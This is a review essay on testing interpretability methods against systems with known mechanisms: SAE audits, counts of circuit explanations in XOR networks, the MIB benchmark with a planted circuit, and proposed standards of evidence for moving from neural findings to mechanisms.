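| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality between regions | Some correct links, a false one in Donkey Kong and a missing one in Pitfall | The two parts of the decoder work independently, and the accumulator does affect the registers |
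| Reducing all activity to six dimensions | Dimensions that track the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes instructions |

Many of these results resemble published findings about brains, and several are true. Dimensionality reduction found a dimension that corresponds to the clock, but Jonas and Kording could identify it only because they compared it with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. None of the analyses revealed the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions.

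Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is unlike a brain. Brains are noisy and redundant, their neurons have far more inputs than transistors do, and they evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Brain areas may also be more strongly modular, which would make tuning more informative. But Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and can be subjected to any experiment.

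This reply is more convincing for the sorting of transistors by game than for the analysis of their tuning. A general-purpose processor runs every game on the same circuits, so sorting its transistors by game was bound to mislead, whereas brains may share circuits between tasks less. The problem with tuning applies to any system. The study shows that these methods can give plausible but uninformative results, but not how often they do so in brains.

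### Latents that match a feature but never activate

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested sparse autoencoders on a toy network that compresses 32 input features into 8 activations, then tries to rebuild the features:

h = Wx and x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each feature is absent from 95% of the inputs, so several can share the 8 dimensions without often interfering. Training gave some features more weight than others, and the network kept 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. The columns of W are the true directions of the features, so Bal could compare them directly with the directions the SAEs learned.

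The SAEs had 128 latents, and only the k most active could be on at once. Bal matched each of the 22 features with the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, and counted the feature as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90. With k = 4, the SAEs recovered every feature in all three training runs, a "recovery precision" of 1.00, but with k = 13 the average recovery precision was 0.11.

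Bal then tested the matched latents of one SAE of each kind by intervening on them:

- For ablation, Bal presented the feature alone, set the latent to 0 and ran the rest of the network. The ablation specificity is the drop in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs.
- For steering, Bal presented inputs without the feature, switched the latent on and measured how much the feature's output rose relative to the others.

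The median ablation specificity was 168.8 for k = 4 and exactly 0 for k = 13. In the k = 13 SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present, so ablating them changed nothing. Those 17 are 77% of all the matches, and only one of them had passed the 0.90 bar. But according to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of the features that pass the bar are causally inert. The k = 4 result is more worrying, because two latents had cosines above 0.9999 and still never activated.

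Bal later retrained both SAEs with a procedure designed to give identical results on every run, and repeated the audit:

| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered features whose latent never activated | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |

The counts for k = 13 changed to 19 and 4 on a different operating system. Bal attributes the changes since the first audit to the new procedure, which led to different weights. But something else may have changed too, because recovery for k = 13 rose from 11% to 82%, while the standard deviation across the three earlier runs was only 6 percentage points.

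The second audit also explained the perfect matches that never activated. The toy network had stored some features in pairs, with each pair sharing a single direction, where 1 meant feature A and −1 meant feature B. The SAE learned one latent for each of these directions. Because the SAE's encoder replaces negative numbers with 0, the latent activates for A and never for B. Its direction still matches both features perfectly if we ignore the sign. Feature absorption produces the same symptom, but this failure doesn't require one concept to be more general than another.

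These latents failed only the ablation test. When Bal set one of them to a negative value, the output for its feature B rose with a specificity of 310, among the highest in the audit. This is not very surprising, because a negative value adds B's true direction to the activations, but the encoder could never produce such a value by itself. A signed cosine would have been close to −1, making the mismatch obvious, so the study is strong evidence against ignoring the sign and weaker evidence against matching directions in general.

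Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. The true directions in GPT-2 are unknown, so Bal estimated them from example prompts and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the latent for one of them never activated. Seven is too few to estimate how often this happens. Another latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that the closest match often isn't meaningful.

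### Counting the explanations that pass

Researchers can also use networks small enough to let them list the candidate explanations and count how many pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning sets of units and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, consistently with the units feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

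A unit can have several interpretations because the researcher decides which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if we put the boundary at 0.3 and AND if we put it at 0.7.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to find where the network might implement it. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to sets of units with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on arbitrarily complicated alignment maps, but these matches needed only ordinary sets of units.

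The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

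Part of the problem is that the tests are easy to pass. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A circuit also passes if it can do the task alone, even if the full network uses more than that circuit. In the two-unit system with y = max(h1, h2), h1 alone, h2 alone and the pair would all pass, but only the pair describes everything the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

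To see whether the problem persists in larger networks, they trained one to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers were only three units wide, though, so the result is weak evidence about large models. A language model has many more parts that could form alternative circuits, but its tasks also have many more inputs that could rule them out.

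### Planted circuits and a benchmark

Méloux and colleagues' networks have no explanation that was built in as the right one. Researchers can build one in by constructing the mechanism themselves. One way is to compile a network, or translate a program directly into weights, so that every step of the program has a known place. Geiger and colleagues' hand-built equality network is a very small example of a network with a built-in mechanism.

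Another way to make a test system is interchange intervention training, which trains a network to have a chosen causal structure (Tomaszewski, 2026, *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*). It is the reverse of distributed alignment search (DAS), because the researcher chooses where a variable is stored and adjusts the network's weights until swapping activations there has the predicted effects. Other parts of the network may still affect the output unless the training discourages that too.

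Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined a planted circuit with ordinary language models in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and there were four kinds of task:

- naming the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
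- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer given in the prompt
- answering multiple-choice science questions from school tests.

For the first part of the benchmark, a method scores the connections between a model's components, and the highest-scoring ones form the circuit. All other connections carry the activity they would have on a counterfactual input, which usually has a different correct answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

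f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the counterfactual one, and "nothing" means that every connection has been replaced. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, −5 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit. Then f = 8/10 = 0.8. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

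For the model with the planted circuit, Mueller and colleagues could check the connections directly. They calculated the chance that a method scores a real connection above an unused one, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. The results for the recipient task include:

| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (0 is best) | Score on the planted circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
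| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, averaged over changes to the input | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| The same, averaged over changes to the activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Exact patching replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect, which is very slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, and some versions average the gradients calculated at several steps between the two inputs. The version that averages over changes to the input did best on the benchmark overall.

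The methods rank quite differently in the two columns. Exact patching found circuits that reproduced GPT-2's behaviour almost perfectly, but on the planted circuit it tended to score real connections below unused ones. Information flow routes, which compares activations without intervening, did poorly on GPT-2 but about as well as the overall winner on the planted circuit. So a circuit that behaves like the model may not contain the connections the model uses.

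This comparison uses only one planted circuit, and random scores averaged 0.44 on it instead of 0.5, so chance has some influence on the results. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effects of replacing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

In the second part of the benchmark, researchers propose a variable and use interchange interventions to locate it in the model. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might store whether to carry a 1. If we replace that variable with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. DAS generally did best, and SAE latents did no better than ordinary units. When the variable was the position of the correct answer in the easier science questions, DAS averaged 76% across Gemma's layers, compared with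 63% for selected units and 54% for selected latents.

The carry variable was harder to find. In the best layer, DAS reached 65% in Llama and 35% in Gemma, where SAE latents reached 44%. Nobody knows whether these models carry digits, so a low score could mean that the method failed or that the variable doesn't exist. Only the planted circuit can distinguish these possibilities, and this half of the benchmark doesn't include it.

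Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a follow-up competition in which four teams entered ten methods. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its CMD scores were generally close to the best earlier ones, such as 0.02 on GPT-2's recipient task, but it scored 0.45 on Llama's colour questions, where attribution patching had scored 0.09.

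Another team averaged the scores of four methods, and the average did especially well on the benchmark's other measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that favor the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. None of the new methods has a score on the planted circuit, so we can't tell whether they are any closer to finding the right connections.

In the competition's other half, non-linear maps helped considerably in locating variables. But Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps sometimes scored well even on untrained networks, so the competition's gains would be more convincing with an untrained network as a control.

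### Roles hidden from the learner

Most of these tests concern which parts matter, but parts can also be redundant or depend on one another. Tomaszewski built a system of 24 components with known roles and gave a learning program only anonymous labels for them, data on their connections and activity, and the results of interventions. The program could remove components one at a time or in pairs, or substitute one for another. It then had to predict the effects of untried interventions.

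Let C be the effect of removing something. The interaction between components i and j is

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

If each removal has an effect of either 0 or 1, the main cases are:

| Relation | Remove i | Remove j | Remove both | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Complementary (both are needed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

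In 20 new versions of the system, the program identified the critical components perfectly, but so did removing components one at a time or looking at the size of their weights. The program was much better than adding up single effects at finding redundant pairs, with an average precision of 0.54 compared with 0.01, and it found most of the replaceable components. It almost completely failed to find complementary pairs, scoring 0.016, and got the sign of their interaction right only 18% of the time.

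Redundancy may have been easier partly because the program chose many of its pairs for having similar connections and activity, as redundant components are likely to have. Across all untested pairs, adding the two single effects gave an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the program, because most pairs hardly interact. On the redundant and complementary pairs set aside for testing, however, adding the effects did worse than the program (0.054 compared with 0.028). A method can therefore have a low average error and still fail on the pairs that reveal how a system is organised.

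### From known systems to trained models and brains

When a method fails on a known system, there is reason to doubt it on any other system where the cause of the failure is also likely to be present. Language models have backup pathways, so they probably contain rival circuits like those in Méloux and colleagues' networks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. It is less clear how many features in language models share a direction with opposite signs, as features do in Bal's toy network.

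Success on a test system carries over less well to trained models, because the designer usually gives the test system the kind of structure that the methods are designed to find. Bal's features are linear by construction, Tomaszewski's components have distinct roles, and a planted circuit has a definite boundary. A trained model may have none of these properties. The exact patching results show that even the ranking of methods can change between a planted circuit and GPT-2.

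Brains differ even more from these known systems. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor without noise and repeat any experiment exactly, whereas neuroscientists usually record a small and noisy sample of neurons. The known systems also didn't reorganise after a lesion, so a lesion method that gives correct results in all of them could still give wrong results in an animal whose brain reorganises within days.

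## Proposed standards for moving from structure to mechanism

A method that works on a planted circuit may fail on a trained model or a brain. Some researchers have therefore proposed general standards of evidence for claims about unknown mechanisms. Others argue that accurate prediction is often a good enough goal.

### Five questions about a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues divide the step from a finding to a mechanism into five questions:

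1. Which object explains the behaviour: a unit, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across the whole population?
2. Does the system use the information in that object?
3. What does the object do with it?
4. How do the parts depend on one another?
5. What stays the same across conditions and across systems?

A study need not address all of these questions or take them in order, and a later answer may overturn an earlier one. All the answers also depend on how the researcher makes the measurements. For example, the result of replacing activations can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output.

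The first question matters because researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method examines. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded without the neurons individually selective for them. They suggest also examining neighbouring levels, for instance by checking whether the rest of the population carries the same information as a selective unit.

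The result of one intervention usually fits several accounts of what a part does. Suppose the input is 5, and silencing a part lowers the output by 5. The part might pass on the input, or it might add 5 whatever the input is. If the input is 8, silencing the part should lower the output by 8 if it passes on the input, but by 5 if it always adds 5. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation in advance and derive such predictions from it, including which quantities should not change.

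Their example for the fourth question is Li and colleagues' work on movement planning in mice. Preparatory activity recovered after the researchers silenced the premotor cortex in one hemisphere, but when they silenced it in both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Hu and colleagues conclude that either hemisphere can maintain the plan, and that an intact one can restore the other.

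Answering the fifth question can require revisiting the first. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may learn different latents that still occupy reproducible subspaces. In that case, the subspace is a better candidate for the explanation than any single latent.

These questions are good for choosing the next experiment, but they include no standard for how large an effect must be, or how many alternatives a researcher must exclude, before an answer counts as established.

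### Stating exactly what a claim covers

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the estimand, the class of interventions and the equivalence class behind each claim. The class of interventions is the set of manipulations the claim covers. For example, swapping activations between real inputs and adding a vector of any length are different classes, and a claim that holds for one may fail for the other. Their checklist also includes which alternatives remain, what the researcher varied (such as prompts, random seeds and kinds of ablation), and where the claim stops applying.

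A pilot study examined how often the wording of claims goes beyond the evidence. It rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers twice on Pearl's ladder of causation, once for the method and once for the wording. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of cases. The average was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers.

These percentages are rough. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated the claims under human oversight. When seven models re-rated all the claims, the share with a mismatch ranged from 34% to 66% across models. The study also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say the figures show how readers could interpret the wording, not that the findings are wrong.

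The study's codebook puts the word "encodes" on the top rung, so a researcher who has only a probe and writes "the model encodes X" goes two rungs beyond the evidence. But the checklist puts the same phrase on the lowest rung, where a probe is enough. A researcher could follow the checklist and still count as overclaiming in the study. This inconsistency makes the percentages less reliable, though it supports the paper's claim that the field has no agreed vocabulary.

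### Prediction as a goal in its own right

Benchmarks such as Brain-Score reward models for predicting neural data, regardless of mechanism. Foundation models of neural activity, large networks trained on many recordings, take this approach further. One from 2025, described in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, was trained on recordings from about 135,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. It predicts responses to new stimuli and generalises to new mice. Meta's TRIBE v2 (2026) predicts human fMRI responses to sights, sounds and language. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on such models. It also reports that the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault have debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether successful prediction will also explain the brain.

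The practical case is that predictions can be useful even if nobody understands the model that makes them. Another essay in The Transmitter suggests that they may lead to new drugs and new patterns of brain stimulation. Models can also make experiments cheaper. But a simulation can show only what the model predicts, so Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) goes too far when it says that the model lets researchers test theories without human subjects. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, the model's creators say that its predictions still need experimental testing.

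Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes perturbing predictive models to learn about the brain, somewhat as biologists use laboratory animals. Researchers can intervene on a network far more easily than on a person, but their findings are first about the network. Hu and colleagues would treat them as hypotheses about the brain that need independent evidence.

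Some interpretability researchers also put practical results first. Joshi and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" approach in which Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing measurable tasks where success would bring progress towards an ultimate goal. If the goal is to detect a model's false statements, a probe that detects them has succeeded, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads.

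Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task means little unless it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite evidence that probes built on SAE latents fail when the data change. This is a good objection to relying on a narrow benchmark. It has less force against a pragmatist who tests the probe under the conditions where it will be used, although those conditions may be hard to foresee.

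A recent experiment gives a reason not to infer that a network and a brain share a mechanism just because one predicts the other well. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* describes how Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and their colleagues at York University tested prediction between networks and neurons in both directions. Image-recognition networks predicted recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features poorly. Both can be true because a regression that predicts neurons from a network can ignore network features that don't improve the prediction.

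The poor reverse predictions might be due to recording too few neurons, but this is less likely to be the whole explanation because the researchers found no such imbalance when they compared neurons from two brains. The network features that matched the neurons also predicted human behaviour better than the other features did.

### What better prediction can cost

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that models of neurons have contributed less to understanding as they have become better at predicting. Chirimuuta uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. An oracle that always gave the right answer without showing how would fail this test.

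One example is the population vector algorithm, which researchers used for nearly three decades to infer intended movements from activity in the motor cortex. It assumes that each neuron fires most before movements in one preferred direction, and that its firing falls off as the cosine of the angle between the movement and that direction. The algorithm weights each neuron's preferred direction by how far its firing is above or below average, then adds the weighted directions to get the intended movement.

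Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and the intended movement is at 45°, between right and up. Their weights are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71, and the weighted sum of their preferred directions points to 45°. If a fifth neuron also prefers right, the estimate becomes 34°. We can see without the arithmetic that an extra horizontal neuron will pull diagonal estimates towards the horizontal, so the model passes de Regt's test.

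Researchers now think the algorithm's assumptions are false, because typical neurons don't have cosine tuning and their preferred directions aren't evenly spread. The algorithm still worked surprisingly well in real time because the brain compensated for the bias this uneven spread caused. Later decoders have tended to be harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding doesn't always come from the most accurate representation.

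One objection is that although we understand the population vector algorithm very well, it is less clear how much it helps us understand the motor cortex if its assumptions are false. The trade-off may also change over time, because intelligibility depends partly on what scientists know and can do. Better methods for analysing networks could make today's opaque models easier to reason about.

For now, an opaque model may only add to the problem. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". Another essay in The Transmitter asks whether foundation models have too many parameters for anyone to compress them into ideas people can think with.

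### Causes as predictions that survive intervention

*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, describes a view from machine learning and statistics in which a causal explanation is a prediction that stays correct when someone intervenes.

The essay's example is L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict improvement. If patients take a painkiller, the headaches go away but the improvement remains, so that prediction fails, while a prediction based on dopamine still holds.

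The result depends on the intervention. If doctors only change the dose of L-DOPA, headaches and improvement may still rise and fall together, which would not rule out the false explanation that one causes the other. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the class of interventions. The essay treats invariance as perhaps necessary for causation but not enough to reveal a mechanism, because revealing a mechanism also requires measuring and manipulating the system's parts.

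### What a worst-case result implies

*Trading places* then questions whether the methods that neuroscience and interpretability share can find those mechanisms. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the problem.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a network has 20 units and its output changes only when a researcher silences one particular set of them. Silencing any other set has no effect, so each failure rules out only the set just tried. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets, and the researcher might have to try nearly all of them. With 40 units, there are about a trillion. If the effects of the 20 units simply add up, however, 20 single ablations are enough to predict the effect of removing any combination.

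The worst-case result means no method can guarantee complete understanding of every network with a manageable number of interventions. A fast method therefore has to rely on helpful structure in the network, answer a smaller question, or sometimes fail. The result doesn't imply that any particular trained network or brain is a worst case. Calling these barriers insurmountable, as the essay does, seems too strong for systems whose structure might make the search easier. However, backup pathways make real networks harder to search than the additive example.

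Smaller questions can also take much less work to answer. Testing whether one chosen subspace affects one behaviour doesn't require a search through every subset of units. Fakhar and colleagues, for instance, could estimate each unit's average contribution from a sample of the possible groups of units.

### Locating a fact and editing it

The essay also questions the usual inference that if stimulating or silencing neurons changes a function, those neurons are responsible for it. In artificial networks, researchers can change the output in a specific way by editing weights outside the part that such an experiment identifies.

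Suppose part P of a language model looks up the city for each landmark, and a later part R puts the answer into words. Silencing P removes the answer "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, so a researcher locates the fact in P. The researcher can then make the model answer "Rome" by editing P, or by editing R to output "Rome" whenever the question mentions the Eiffel Tower. The edit to R works even though R never stored the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

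The two edits may affect the model's answers to other questions differently. If another part of the model uses P's output to work out the country, editing P also changes the tower's country to Italy, while editing R leaves it as France. Someone who wants to change only one answer might prefer R, and someone who wants the model's other answers to be consistent with the change might prefer P. Knowing where the fact is stored helps predict these side effects, but doesn't determine which edit is best.

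### Testing "this subspace holds syntax"

The claim "this subspace holds syntax" is too vague to test. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) asks researchers to say which of David Marr's three levels a claim concerns. The computational level covers what the system does, such as completing sentences grammatically. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, such as finding the subject, identifying its number and choosing a matching verb. The implementation level covers the parts that carry out those steps.

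A testable version of the claim is that a model uses a certain subspace to carry the subject's number to the verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". If we replace the subspace's activity with its activity from "The key to the cabinet", the preference should reverse. The proposals would require different evidence:

| | Five questions | Stated estimand | Invariant prediction | Prediction alone |
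|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Whether single units carry the number as well as the subspace does | Accuracy of a probe for the subject's number | How well the subspace predicts the verb | How well a probe detects wrong verbs |
| Intervention | Swap the subspace and follow the effects through later layers | Swap the subspace and measure the average change in preference for "are" over "is" | Change the nearest noun, then swap the subspace | None |
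| Control | A random subspace of the same size, and a check that tense doesn't change | Sentences whose first noun isn't the subject | A prediction from the nearest noun, which should fail | A simple rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun |
| New condition | Models trained from other random seeds | Every sentence type the claim names | Kinds of edit not used to find the subspace | The text on which people will use the probe |

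The control for the stated estimand matters because a subspace that held the first noun's number would also pass the swap test on "The keys to the cabinet", where the first noun is the subject. In "Near the cabinet, the keys", the first noun is singular and the subject is plural, so the two explanations predict different verbs. The subspace might also directly promote the word "are". To exclude this, we could check whether the swap also changes the choice between "fall" and "falls", or between "themselves" and "itself".

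De Regt's criterion adds a test of the explanation. Someone who accepts the explanation should be able to predict, without running the model, which new sentences the swap will affect.

Even if the subspace passed all these tests, saying it "holds syntax" would claim too much, because agreement in number is only a small part of syntax. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered much more, since distances in its subspace approximate whole parse trees, but that result is observational. A corresponding intervention would change which noun the verb depends on without changing the words. If an edit to the model's representation made "cabinet" the subject of "The keys to the cabinet", the model should switch from "are" to "is", even though "keys" is still plural.
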